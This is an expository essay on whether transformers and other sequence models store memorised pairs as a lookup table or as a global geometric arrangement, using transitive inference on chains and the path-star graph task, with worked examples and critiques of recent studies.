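# Do transformers learn more than pairwise associations? Transitive inference and path memorisation

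## What would it mean for a model to learn more than pairs?

Transitive inference is the step from "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C" to "A ranks above C". Psychologists have used it for more than fifty years to study reasoning in children and animals. Machine-learning researchers now test neural networks on it, and on a related task in which a network memorises the individual links of a map and must then find a route. In both tasks, the network memorises links between neighbours. It could store these links as separate pairs, or it could give every item a place in a common arrangement, which would also relate items that never appeared together in training.

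The networks discussed here are sequence models, which receive a string of tokens (words, pieces of words or arbitrary symbols) and predict the next one. The two relevant designs are the transformer and Mamba. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position can draw directly on earlier ones. Mamba instead carries a fixed-size summary along the sequence, which it updates with each token.

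Both begin by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. If each embedding had two numbers, we could draw it as an arrow on a plane. Real models use hundreds of numbers, but their embeddings still have lengths and directions. The embeddings start out random, and training usually adjusts them along with the model's other parameters. To produce an output, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Many models reuse the input embeddings to compute these scores, so the arrangement of the embeddings directly affects the answers.

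The usual training objective penalises the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for facts of this kind. Gradient descent then adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The formula contains no term that rewards a tidy arrangement of the embeddings.

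A model can use facts stored in its parameters or facts given in its prompt. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with people. Almost anyone can say at once that a windmill is larger than a toaster, although they have probably never compared the two before. But someone who has just heard that Leo is taller than Max, Owen taller than Zoe and Max taller than Owen may need a moment to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. The windmill case corresponds to in-weights learning, where training has changed the network's parameters and the prompt contains no relevant facts. The case of Leo and Zoe corresponds to in-context learning, where the prompt supplies the facts and the parameters stay the same.

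*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) used the same seven images of handwritten characters to create both conditions. In the in-weights condition, the images kept one fixed order throughout training. In the in-context condition, every sequence put the images in a new random order and listed all the neighbouring pairs, with the correct answers, before the question.

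### A chain of five items

A set of pairwise facts forms a graph, a collection of nodes with links between some of them. The smallest useful example is the chain A–B–C–D–E, where a model is trained only on the four links A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. The chain can represent a ranking or a map. For a ranking, the model is given two items and must predict which comes first. For a map, it is given one node and must predict a node linked to it, and training on this task is called edge memorisation. The other six of the ten possible pairs never occur in training: A–C, B–D, C–E, A–D, B–E and A–E.

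If the model stores the four links as a lookup table, A–C and A–E are both missing from it, and nothing in the table indicates that C is two steps from A and E is four. If the model instead places the five items at equal intervals on a line, it needs only the neighbouring pairs to do so, but the line also includes the distance from A to C and the longer distance from A to E. The items are also in order along the line, so a model that can compare two positions can rank any two items.

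### The two definitions

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) call the lookup table associative memory and the arrangement geometric memory. Their lay summary compares associative memory to a table with a country in one column and an adjacent country in the other, and geometric memory to an atlas, in which each country has a location close to its neighbours.

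In the definitions, u and v are nodes, and f(u)[v] is the logit that the model gives to v as the next token after the input u. A model has memorised a graph associatively if f(u)[v] is high only where u and v share a link. The simplest form is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

Φ(u) is the embedding of u, a column of m numbers. The small ᵀ turns the column into a row, so the whole product is a single number. W is an m-by-m table of numbers that stores the links. It is the sum of one grid per link, where each grid is the outer product of the two linked embeddings and contains every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. The embeddings are arbitrary and can even be random, since random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

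That last property makes the lookup work. If the embeddings have length one and are exactly perpendicular, the score of A with C is 0. Each link x–y contributes the overlap of A with x times the overlap of y with C. Perpendicular embeddings have zero overlap, so only an A–C link could contribute, and the chain has no such link. The score of A with E is also 0, while the score of A with B is 1. The chain can't be reconstructed from the embeddings alone, because it is stored entirely in W. The notion is older than this debate, and *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) defines a linear associative memory in nearly the same way, as a trainable matrix between fixed input and output embeddings.

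Geometric memory does without W. A model has memorised a graph geometrically if f(u)[v] reflects some notion of closeness over several hops, a hop being one step along a link. The simplest form is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v),

where the dot means that one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. For arrows of equal length this dot product is largest when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Here Φ cannot be arbitrary, since the graph has to be present in the arrangement of the arrows. For the chain, bend the line into an arc: five arrows of length one, each turned 30 degrees from the last. Neighbours then score 0.87, items two steps apart 0.50, items three steps apart 0, and A with E −0.50. (Each item scores highest with itself, at 1. Noroozizadeh and colleagues set this aside as a detail, because trained networks generally seem to suppress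 such self-matches by a separate mechanism.)

In the ranking version, the readout compares positions. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, assumes a fixed direction in embedding space and scores each item by its position along it. The sign of the difference between two scores determines which item comes first. Transitivity then follows automatically, as *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* also points out, because if A's score exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's.

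Dropping W does not guarantee a global arrangement, though. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give a counterexample for this kind of chain. Let A be (1,1,0,0,0,0), B (0,1,1,0,0,0), C (0,0,1,1,0,0), and so on, with each item sharing one coordinate with the next. These embeddings are structured, and their dot products identify every link. But A shares no coordinate with C or E, so its dot product with each is zero. This local geometry contains no more information about distant pairs than the lookup table does.

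| Score of A with | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table: perpendicular embeddings, links held in W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local geometry: neighbours share one coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Global geometry: arrows 30 degrees apart on an arc | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also widen the definition to cover models whose logits look purely local although their embeddings carry more information. For example, the logits can have the form Φ(u)ᵀ Λ Φ(v), where Λ holds one number per coordinate, some positive and some negative. The coordinates are eigenvectors of the graph, patterns that describe its shape from coarse to fine. Such a model can reproduce the links of the chain exactly, with 1 for neighbours and 0 for every other pair, while one coordinate of its embeddings is positive for A and B, zero for C and negative for D and E. The model outputs 0 for both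 A–C and A–E, but a probe (a small, separate predictor trained on the embeddings afterwards) could still use that coordinate to tell one end of the chain from the other. The arrangement may also be in a later layer rather than in the token embeddings.

This extension is useful, but it blurs the boundary between a lookup table and a geometric model. If every coordinate in the example has the same scale, the five embeddings are perpendicular to one another, and the model is the lookup table in rotated coordinates. The model becomes more geometric as the scales become less equal, with the embeddings spreading out more along the coordinates that describe the overall shape of the chain.

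### Why the training data do not decide

Each row of the table fits the training data. Ignoring self-matches, an item's linked neighbours always score highest. For the input A, for example, B outscores every other item. Increasing all the scores in proportion brings the predicted probabilities arbitrarily close to the correct ones. The training objective depends only on the model's probabilities for the trained links, so all three arrangements can bring the penalty near its minimum.

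The lookup table is also possible in practice. On several small graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained only the one layer between them. The network still memorised every link. So the question is which form of storage gradient descent produces when the data permit both, and whether the model then uses it to answer.

A further difficulty is that even a complete record of a network's outputs, on every possible input, may not determine its internal organisation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) demonstrates this for two-layer linear networks, the simplest networks with a hidden layer. Their weights can vary continuously, reshaping the hidden representation and changing what a linear probe can decode, while the output stays exactly the same. Earlier work on such networks also proved the reverse, that identical representational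 geometries can go with different functions, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) recounts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two four-unit systems, one with feedback among all its units and the other a feed-forward chain, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way from all sixteen starting states.

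For the chain A–E, this means that testing a model on untrained pairs can distinguish the arc from the lookup table, since the two give different scores to A–C. Distinguishing the lookup table from the local geometry, or from a model that is geometric only in the wider sense, requires examining the model's internals.

### What would count as evidence

The obvious test is to ask about pairs that training left out. Singh trains a small transformer on pairs of neighbouring items, in both directions, and tests it on all the other pairs. A pure lookup table has no entry for these pairs and should do no better than chance.

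However, a model could get most of the untrained pairs right without learning an order. In the ranking version, A comes first in all its comparisons and E always comes last, so a model that had learned only how often each item comes first would get five of the six untrained pairs right. It could not decide B–D, because B, C and D each come first half the time. B–D is therefore the only untrained pair on this short chain that tests for an order. Longer chains are better because they have many more untrained pairs that don't include either end item.

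A model might also reach the right answer by working through the links one at a time, from B to C and from C to D. Russin and colleagues use errors to distinguish this from reading off positions on a line. If the positions are slightly noisy, items far apart are harder to confuse, so accuracy rises with distance. If the model goes link by link, each extra link adds another chance of a mistake, so accuracy falls with distance. When a model makes no errors, accuracy can't show either pattern, so Singh uses the logit margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, which can keep growing with distance after accuracy has reached its ceiling. The distance pattern is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it depends on assumptions about noise. Counting how often each item comes first would also produce some of it, because A–E, the most distant pair, also has the greatest difference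 in counts.

The most direct check inside the model is to compare the embeddings with one another using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two embeddings after both have been scaled to length one. A heatmap of the similarities for all pairs should resemble noise if the embeddings are arbitrary. A local geometry produces a bright band beside the diagonal and nothing beyond it, while a global geometry produces similarities that fade gradually as the number of steps between two items increases. Noroozizadeh and colleagues treat this gradual fading as confirmation of a global geometry. They warn that a heatmap showing only the direct links does not rule one out, because the large-scale information can be present but obscured by the rest.

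Principal component analysis finds the directions, called components, along which the embeddings vary most. Singh computes the share of the variance that falls on the first component, and the correlation between the items' positions along it and their true ranks. Using only the first component can miss an order that appears on a later one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model, the digit 0 lies so far from the other digits that it dominates the first component, and the order of the digits appears on the second.

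The method can also find an order where there is hardly any. In the local geometry above, items more than one step apart share nothing, yet their positions on the first component correlate with true rank at 0.95. The correlation is still 0.85 for a chain of fifteen items. This happens because the links overlap from end to end, and the direction of greatest variance runs along them. A high rank correlation on the first component therefore does not rule out purely local storage, so the dot products between distant items are also needed.

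Pictures in two or three dimensions have the same fault, often to a greater degree. Noroozizadeh and colleagues print many pictures of chains, rings and grids that look convincingly like the original graph. They warn in an appendix that a model with only local geometry could also produce such a picture, because the drawing method may itself add global information. They made most of the pictures with UMAP, a program that starts from each point's nearest neighbours and arranges all the points on the page so that neighbours stay together. If B's embedding resembles only those of A and C, and C's only those of B and D, UMAP can draw the chain in the right order. The program has then joined up the links, when the picture was supposed to show that the model had done so. The pictures are still useful for noticing that the embeddings are not random, which is roughly how Noroozizadeh and colleagues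 recommend using them.

Trained probes can find information that a heatmap or a first component does not show, but a probe with enough parameters can also fit anything. If the embeddings of A, B, C, D and E are perpendicular, a linear probe can assign them any numbers, including their correct ranks. A probe should therefore be tested on items it was not trained on. With perpendicular embeddings it fails this test, because what it learned from A, B, D and E has no bearing on C. Ravfogel and colleagues run this test on networks that have memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects. Their probes recover the facts almost perfectly from the embeddings of subjects held out of the probe's training. A control makes this result persuasive. When they freeze the embeddings at random values and train the rest of the network, it can still memorise the facts, given enough dimensions, but the probes on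 the embeddings fall to chance.

This standard is still somewhat lenient for a chain. A probe trained on every item except C would place C correctly under the local geometry, because C shares one coordinate with B and another with D. Singh leaves out one item at a time with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but holding out a whole stretch of the chain would be stricter.

None of these measurements establishes that the model uses the arrangement when it answers, because embeddings can contain information that the model doesn't use. Interventions test this by changing the representation and observing the output. For the chain, one would move C's embedding to a point beyond E and check whether the model now ranks C last. Singh describes the existing evidence as correlational and leaves such experiments to future work. Ravfogel and colleagues ran interventions in their small networks. They altered a subject's internal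 representation just enough to swap one stored attribute for another. The model's answer changed to match, while its answers about the subject's other attributes mostly stayed the same. They then froze the trained network, invented a new set of facts and wrote these into the subject embeddings alone. The network answered a substantial share of the new questions, which a lookup table in the frozen layers could not have done.

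Noroozizadeh and colleagues run a related check on their simplest network, which has one layer between the input and output embeddings. They edit that layer so that it can only stretch, shrink or flip each main direction of the embeddings, without mixing one direction into another. If every linked pair still outscores every unlinked one, the embeddings must hold the graph. A failed check is weaker evidence, because a different edit of the same kind might have worked. Networks with many layers have no comparably clean separation between the two modes of storage. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to tell the modes apart there, and they suspect that a trained transformer contains some of each.

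## Does a transformer trained only on neighbouring pairs rank distant items?

The transitive inference experiment that researchers now run on transformers began with children. In 1971 the psychologists Bryant and Trabasso published a study in which, as Singh describes it, subjects learn comparisons between adjacent items and then judge pairs that lie further apart. Children typically succeed at transitive inference from about the age of five, according to *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*. Many animals also succeed, including the primates, birds, rodents and insects that Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) mention in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, suggests that success in such varied species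 points to an explanation simpler than logical reasoning.

A mental number line is one such explanation. If people read positions off such a line, their accuracy should rise with the distance between items, but if they work through the links one at a time, it should fall. If each link is recalled correctly 95% of the time, both links from A to C are recalled correctly 90% of the time, and all four links from A to E only 81% of the time. If instead the items sit one unit apart on a line and each position has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit, neighbours come out in the right order 76% of the time, items two steps apart 92% of the time, and items four steps apart more than 99% of the time. Russin and colleagues call the step-by-step view algebraic and the number-line view geometric.

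People and animals mostly show the geometric pattern. According to *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys were nearly perfect after one session on pairs such as A–G and B–H, yet still made many errors on adjacent pairs. They also answered faster on distant pairs. Psychologists call this the symbolic distance effect. Subjects also do better on pairs that contain the first or last item of the order, which is called the terminal-item effect. Some studies also find a memorisation effect, where subjects do better on trained pairs than distance alone would predict.

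Some of the order in a learned ranking also seems to come from the learner. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* reports that people who saw the same few local comparisons each settled on a stable and self-consistent ranking, but the rankings differed from person to person and from the true order. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) describes earlier work showing that animals rank items even when the feedback is random.

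### Recurrent networks as a precursor

Kay and colleagues gave the task to recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. Each of the seven items was a random list of 100 numbers. The network received one item, then a second after a delay, and had to choose the higher-ranked one. Training covered only neighbouring pairs. Kay and colleagues trained 200 networks in each of ten settings, and all 2,000 learned every training pair. The table shows how many in each setting also got every untrained pair right.

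| Initial strength of recurrent weights | Penalty on weights and activity | All weights trainable | Only recurrent weights trainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 200 | 181 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 198 | 165 |
| 2 | none | 192 | 110 |
| 4 | none | 162 | 65 |

In all ten settings, the networks learned the same task and scored perfectly on the training pairs, so the difference must come from the networks and how they learn. Weak initial weights, a strong penalty, and being able to adjust the weights that receive the items all helped. Simpler networks receive both items at once, so they have no delay to bridge. All 100 logistic regressions and all 100 multi-layer networks of this kind ranked every untrained pair correctly.

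These simpler networks use what Kay and colleagues call a subtractive solution. An item's rank determines how strongly a unit responds, and its position in the pair (left or right) determines the sign of the response. Adding the two responses therefore subtracts one rank from the other. The most tightly constrained recurrent networks do something similar over time. The first item moves the network's state to a point on a line where items are ordered by rank. During the delay, the state rotates by about half a turn, which flips its sign. The second item then adds its own position on the line, leaving the difference between the two.

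Kay and colleagues added noise to the networks to produce errors that they could compare with those of living subjects. All the variants then showed the symbolic distance effect and the terminal-item effect. The analysis included only networks that had generalised perfectly, so it describes how successful networks behave but not how often networks succeed. Kay and colleagues also tested people on the version of the task with a delay. The participants' behaviour did not fit the class of networks that typically use the subtractive solution, which leaves some doubt about whether people solve this version by the same subtraction.

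Miconi and Kay (2023), in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, studied a network that learns a new order within a single episode by changing its own connections. The first 20 trials of an episode contain only neighbouring pairs, yet the network later does worst on those pairs. Miconi and Kay also attribute this to subtraction, since imprecision in two items' positions is less likely to obscure a large difference between them. This network is weaker evidence for a spontaneous tendency towards order than the recurrent networks of Kay and colleagues, because its designers rewarded it over many episodes for ranking distant pairs correctly, a reward the recurrent networks never had.

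### Seven images in a fixed order

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* applied the task to a transformer. In its in-weights experiment, seven images, A to G, had a fixed order. The network consisted only of two attention layers, which let one position in a sequence draw on others. Each input sequence began with random, unrelated image pairs and random labels, which did not help predict the answer. Two neighbouring images from the fixed order followed, and the network had to output +1 if the first ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower. Training ran for 14,000 iterations of 128 sequences each.

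On pairs that it had never seen, the network was above chance at every distance. Its accuracy rose with distance, and it did especially well on pairs containing A or G. (The same architecture behaved quite differently when the facts were in the prompt.)

These three findings are weaker than they look. A network that had learned only that A always wins and G always loses, and guessed whenever neither was present, would be right on 70% of the pairs two steps apart, 75% of those three steps apart, 83% of those four steps apart and all of those further apart. It would therefore score above chance at every distance, improve with distance and show a strong terminal-item effect, without having learned any order among B, C, D, E and F.

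A principal component analysis of the network's final-layer activity for every possible pair of images gives better evidence. The first component explained about 41% of the variance. It separated the pairs whose answer is +1 from those whose answer is −1 and arranged them continuously by signed distance, with neighbouring pairs near the centre and A–G and G–A at the two extremes. A network that had learned only about the end items would have put B–F, four steps apart, in the same place as C–D. The second component, with about 11% of the variance, seemed to reflect which image came second.

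This is an arrangement of pairs, so it shows the positions of single items only indirectly, through their differences. The images also entered the network as fixed lists of numbers from a separate image-recognition model, with both images of a pair joined into one token. A single linear layer can compute a difference of scores from such a token without attention. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn the subtractive solution, but the solution doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

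The paper is inconsistent about the memorisation effect, which is extra accuracy on trained pairs. This effect would be a sign that the network had also stored the pairs individually. According to the introduction, the in-weights model shows it along with the other two effects, but the results section describes no clear memorisation effect, even though the model trained only on neighbouring pairs. The results section is the better guide because it describes the actual measurements.

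### Longer chains with trainable embeddings

Singh's experiment bears more directly on how a model arranges its items. Each item is a separate token whose embedding starts out random and changes in training. The model receives one item, a question mark and a second item, and must predict which of two relation tokens is correct. It therefore has to use attention to bring information about the first item to the final position. The transformer has one layer and two attention heads, and Singh trained it for up to 50,000 steps on chains of 10, 15 and 20 items. He reports about 50,000 parameters, which fits the wider version he used for the chain of 20. With the 32-dimensional embeddings he used for the shorter chains, the model would have fewer than 15,000.

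On the chain of 15 there are 28 training pairs, counting both directions, and 182 untrained ones. According to Singh, accuracy on the untrained pairs is at ceiling once the model has learned the order. Learning only which items are at the two ends would give about 64% accuracy, so this model has also learned the order of the interior items. The items' positions along the first principal component of the embeddings correlate with their true ranks at 0.96. Both the logit margin and the distance between two items on this component grow with the number of steps between them in the chain, as the symbolic distance effect predicts.

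All of these results come from the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that had the highest accuracy on the held-out distant pairs. Choosing it this way inflates the results, because accuracy on those pairs changes during training and the highest of many readings tends to include some luck. The model also got worse after its peak, so the results don't describe the model at the end of training. Accuracy on the training pairs can't be used to find the best checkpoint, because the model gets those pairs right almost from the start. Finding it requires the answers for the distant pairs, which the model was supposed to infer. A fairer method would choose the checkpoint using half of the distant pairs and report accuracy on the other half. Luck is unlikely to produce a correct ranking of 182 pairs, so the experiment does show that the model has a global order at some point in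 training, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary training run would end with one.

The shape of Singh's curve is evidence against purely local storage, in which only neighbours' embeddings share a coordinate. Such embeddings can also produce a high rank correlation, but their first component doubles back, so that the fourth item from each end lies furthest out and the first and last items lie no further from the centre than the immediate neighbours of the middle item. In Singh's model, the positions climb steadily from one end of the chain to the other, and the end items lie further out than a straight line would put them.

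### One score per item

If a network gives every item a single score and compares scores, transitivity follows automatically, as explained above. The symbolic distance effect does too. Write r for an item's score. The output for the pair A–B is

f(A, B) = r_A − r_B,

and a positive output means that A ranks higher. Training makes the differences between neighbours positive. The output for A–E is the sum of the four differences between A and E, so it is larger than any of the four alone.

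*A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) calls a representation additive if each item adds its own share to the output in this way. Additive representations arise easily, for instance when a network represents the first and second items in separate sets of units and adds up weighted inputs from both. Training on both A–B and B–A then makes an item's contribution in second place the negative of its contribution in first place. The key assumption is that an item's contribution doesn't depend on its partner. A lookup table violates this assumption, because its entry for A–B is unrelated to its entry for A–C.

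Scores also produce a characteristic mistake. Miconi and Kay taught their network two separate lists, A–B–C–D and E–F–G–H, without telling it which list came first. If the first list is assumed to rank higher, the network did far worse than chance on neighbouring pairs across the lists, such as D–E. It put E above D because E was at the top of its list and D was at the bottom. Step-by-step reasoning could not rank D and E, because no chain of links connects them. Miconi and Kay note that animals transfer rank between lists in the same way.

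### Singh's minimum-norm argument

The additive form explains why the order is right. Singh also offers a proof that the embeddings should lie on a straight line with equal gaps. He assumes the fixed readout direction described earlier and requires each item's score to exceed the previous item's by at least some margin γ. Among the embeddings that meet this requirement, he looks for those with the smallest total squared length, reasoning that weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters) favours small embeddings.

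The proof first splits each embedding into a part along the readout direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds length without affecting the score, so the smallest embeddings have none and all lie on one line. If a gap on this line were wider than γ, moving everything above it down a little and everything below it up a little would reduce the total squared length. Every gap in the smallest solution must therefore equal γ. For the chain A–E with γ = 1, the scores are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

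The argument is correct, but by assuming a single readout direction, Singh has assumed that every item has one score. Any embeddings that meet the margin requirement then rank all pairs correctly, whatever their length or arrangement. Choosing the smallest ones only puts the items on a straight line and evens out the gaps between them. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why a transformer would give each item one score. It also doesn't show that a network needs weight decay to rank distant pairs, which is disputed.

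### Why the end items lie further apart

The equal gaps also conflict with Singh's own measurements, in which the end items sit apart and the interior items bunch together. Singh argues that this pattern follows from the theory, because the equal gaps depend on every item taking part in the same number of comparisons. In a chain, interior items take part in two and end items in only one, so he argues that the end items can move outward with a smaller penalty. He connects this with the terminal-item effect.

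But his proof doesn't need that assumption. In the problem he solves, each end item already appears in only one comparison, yet the solution has equal gaps. Moving A outward from 2 to 2.5 would meet the margin requirement just as well, but it would make A's embedding longer. So the stretched ends need another explanation. Treating the margins as targets that the model is penalised for missing is enough to explain them.

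For the chain A–E, let the target for each neighbouring difference be 1, and minimise

(r_A − r_B − 1)² + (r_B − r_C − 1)² + (r_C − r_D − 1)² + (r_D − r_E − 1)² + λ(r_A² + r_B² + r_C² + r_D² + r_E²).

The first four terms penalise the model for missing the targets. The last term penalises large scores, and λ sets its weight. By symmetry C must score 0, D must be the negative of B, and E the negative of A. Setting the derivatives to zero leaves two equations:

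(1 + λ) r_A = 1 + r_B and (2 + λ) r_B = r_A.

At λ = 1 the second equation gives r_A = 3r_B. Putting this into the first gives 6r_B = 1 + r_B, so r_B is 0.2 and r_A is 0.6. The table shows the solution for other values of λ.

| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 | −1.60 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
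| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.092 | 0.008 | 0 | −0.008 | −0.092 | 0.084 | 0.008 |

For this chain, the outer gap is 1 + λ times the inner one. As λ approaches 0, the gaps become equal, which is Singh's hard-margin solution. For any larger λ, the outer gaps are wider than the inner ones, which produces the terminal-item effect. At λ = 1, the pairs A–C and B–D have margins of 0.6 and 0.4, although both are two steps apart. The neighbours A and B also have a margin of 0.4, so the terminal-item effect cancels the effect of distance between A–B and B–D.

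The reason is close to the one Singh gives. The comparison with A pushes B's score down, and the comparison with C pushes it up. If all the scores started at zero, these pushes would cancel, and only A and E would move at first. B would then rise because A's rise had weakened the downward push. Each step towards the centre passes on only part of the movement, and the penalty pulls every score back towards zero. B therefore settles above zero only if the comparison with C pushes harder than the comparison with A, and a comparison pushes harder when the gap between the two scores is smaller. The same reasoning applies to Singh's model, although it trains under a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one.

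In the last row of the table, the scores of B, C and D are almost equal, so the model is close to just counting wins and losses. The three items are still ranked correctly, but the margins are so small that a little noise would hide the order. The value of λ therefore determines where a model lies on a continuum from counting wins to reading a number line.

These soft targets could also explain the correlation of 0.96. Singh's proposition predicts equal gaps, which would give a correlation of exactly 1. Solving the squared-error problem for a chain of 15 with λ = 0.16 gives wider gaps near the ends, which lower the correlation to 0.96. This match is weak evidence, because ordinary noise in the embeddings would also lower the correlation. A proper test would be to train the model on one chain with several strengths of weight decay and check whether the outer gaps widen relative to the inner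 ones.

### Scores and stored pairs in the same network

Most networks are not purely additive. Some of their units respond to combinations of inputs, such as the particular pair A–B, and the network can use these units to memorise the pair. Lippl and colleagues call this part of a representation conjunctive, and found that a single number, the conjunctivity factor, determines how such a network behaves on transitive inference. Cheng and Lippl give the equations.

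They consider a network whose internal representations stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights that read them out. Items have no features in common, so the similarity between the representations of two pairs depends only on whether the pairs are identical, share an item in the same position or have no such overlap. Call these similarities κ_s, κ_o and κ_d. The conjunctivity factor is

α = 1 − 2(κ_o − κ_d)/(κ_s − κ_d).

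If sharing one item makes two pairs exactly half as similar as identical pairs, α is 0 and the network is purely additive. If sharing an item adds no similarity, α is 1 and the network is a lookup table. Networks with one hidden layer of random weights typically have an α between 0 and 0.3, and with ReLU units, a very common type, it is about 0.15.

The output for a pair is then the difference between two scores plus an entry t from the lookup table, and the table has entries only for pairs that occurred in training. There are many ways to divide the work between the two. Cheng and Lippl show that the solution with the smallest readout weights minimises

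2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared scores) + 1/α × (sum of squared table entries).

When α is small, table entries require much larger weights than scores. A score is also more useful than a table entry, because each item's score contributes to all of its comparisons. Gradient descent on the readout weights, starting from zero, reaches the same smallest-weight solution, as Cheng and Lippl note. A preference for small weights can therefore arise without weight decay.

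If the network has to fit the trained pairs in the chain A–E exactly, its lookup table must supply whatever the score differences leave short of 1. Substituting this shortfall into the formula gives the worked example above, with λ = 2α/(1 − α), so the row for λ = 1 also describes a network with α = 1/3 and no weight decay. Its scores for A to E are 0.6, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.6, and its lookup table adds 0.6 for A–B and D–E, and 0.8 for B–C and C–D.

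In such a network, all the trained pairs have a margin of 1. The margins of the untrained pairs depend on the scores alone and are 0.4 for B–D, 0.6 for A–C and C–E, 0.8 for A–D and B–E, and 1.2 for A–E. The network ranks every pair correctly, but it shows a strong memorisation effect because the trained pairs have larger margins than all the others except A–E. At the more typical α of 0.15, B–D has a margin of 0.92 and A–C one of 1.08, so hardly any memorisation effect is left. The absence of the effect in the seven-image transformer therefore suggests that it relied very little on stored pairs. However, heavy regularisation could also hide the effect by shrinking the table's contribution.

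Cheng and Lippl's formula gives a correct ranking on the plain task for any α strictly between 0 and 1. A network can therefore memorise every training pair and still rank all the distant pairs correctly, so a strong memorisation effect doesn't mean that the network has only a lookup table.

This theory is limited by its assumption that representations are fixed. Lippl and colleagues also studied networks in what they call the rich regime, where training substantially changes the internal representations. This usually improves generalisation, but on transitive inference these networks generalised poorly and behaved oddly. They too minimised a norm, but it was the norm of their hidden weights, which produced a local encoding that isn't transitive. A preference for small weights is therefore not enough to produce an order, because the result depends on which weights are kept small.

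This result is hard to reconcile with some of the others. Singh's transformer reshapes its embeddings completely and still learns the order, at least for a while. Kay and colleagues' recurrent networks generalised most reliably when they started from weak connections, which normally lead to more reshaping. One possible reason is that Singh's model has to use the same embedding for an item whatever its partner, while a hidden unit that receives both items at once can specialise in a few neighbouring pairs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

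### Fine-tuned language models and an exception to the order

The theory should fit best where training changes a network only slightly, as in fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models of one to four billion parameters on questions about which of two sports teams or poker hands was likely to win. Some of the teams had invented names, so the models could not have learned their order beforehand. After training on neighbouring pairs alone, the models generalised to distant pairs, with lower accuracy for items in the middle of the order.

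The models then learned an order of nine items, A to I, with one exception: F beats D, although D beats E and E beats F. No set of scores can represent such a loop, so the models needed stored pairs for the loop and scores for the rest. The theory predicts that in a network that relies on both, scores will rise from D to F, against the true order. This lowers the scores of the items before the loop and raises those of the items after it. If the network is conjunctive enough, or the penalty on its weights is strong enough, it should wrongly rank G above C, a pair it never trained on.

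Much as predicted, the fine-tuned models mostly ranked items correctly on either side of the loop but were far less reliable on comparisons across it, which some models got wrong more than half the time. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the final readout of Qwen3.5-4B and gradually strengthened the penalty on changes to its weights, its answers on C–G went from correct to systematically wrong, while its answers on A–C became weaker but never fell below chance. A pure lookup table would only guess on C–G, whereas reliably wrong answers require scores that the stored exception has distorted.

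## Can a transformer find its way along a path it memorised one link at a time?

One score per item is enough to rank a chain, but it is no help on a map where many routes leave the same place. Someone standing at that junction has to know which road leads to the destination, and the answer can depend on links far away. The path-star graph isolates this choice. It has a central node, the root, from which many separate paths of equal length lead out, each ending in a leaf. With three paths of three links each, it looks like this:

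```
       a1 --- a2 --- a3
      /
    R ---- b1 --- b2 --- b3
      \
       c1 --- c2 --- c3
```

The task is to list the nodes from the root to a given leaf. For the leaf a3, the answer is R, a1, a2, a3. A reader can work out the path from these labels, but a model receives arbitrary tokens, such as 12 for a1 and 57 for a3. The only choice is at the root, because every later node has just one link leading outwards.

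The task is easy to solve backwards. Every node has only one link towards the root, so one can follow the links from a3 to a2 to a1 and then reverse the list. But a model that writes from left to right has to name a1 before a2 and a3, even though this method reaches a1 last.

### With the graph in the prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to test whether next-token training can teach a model to plan ahead. Every prompt contained a new graph, written as a list of links in random order, followed by the root and the goal leaf. All the graphs in an experiment had the same shape, but their labels were drawn at random from 100 numbers. A model therefore could not memorise one graph and had to learn a general method from the 200,000 training examples.

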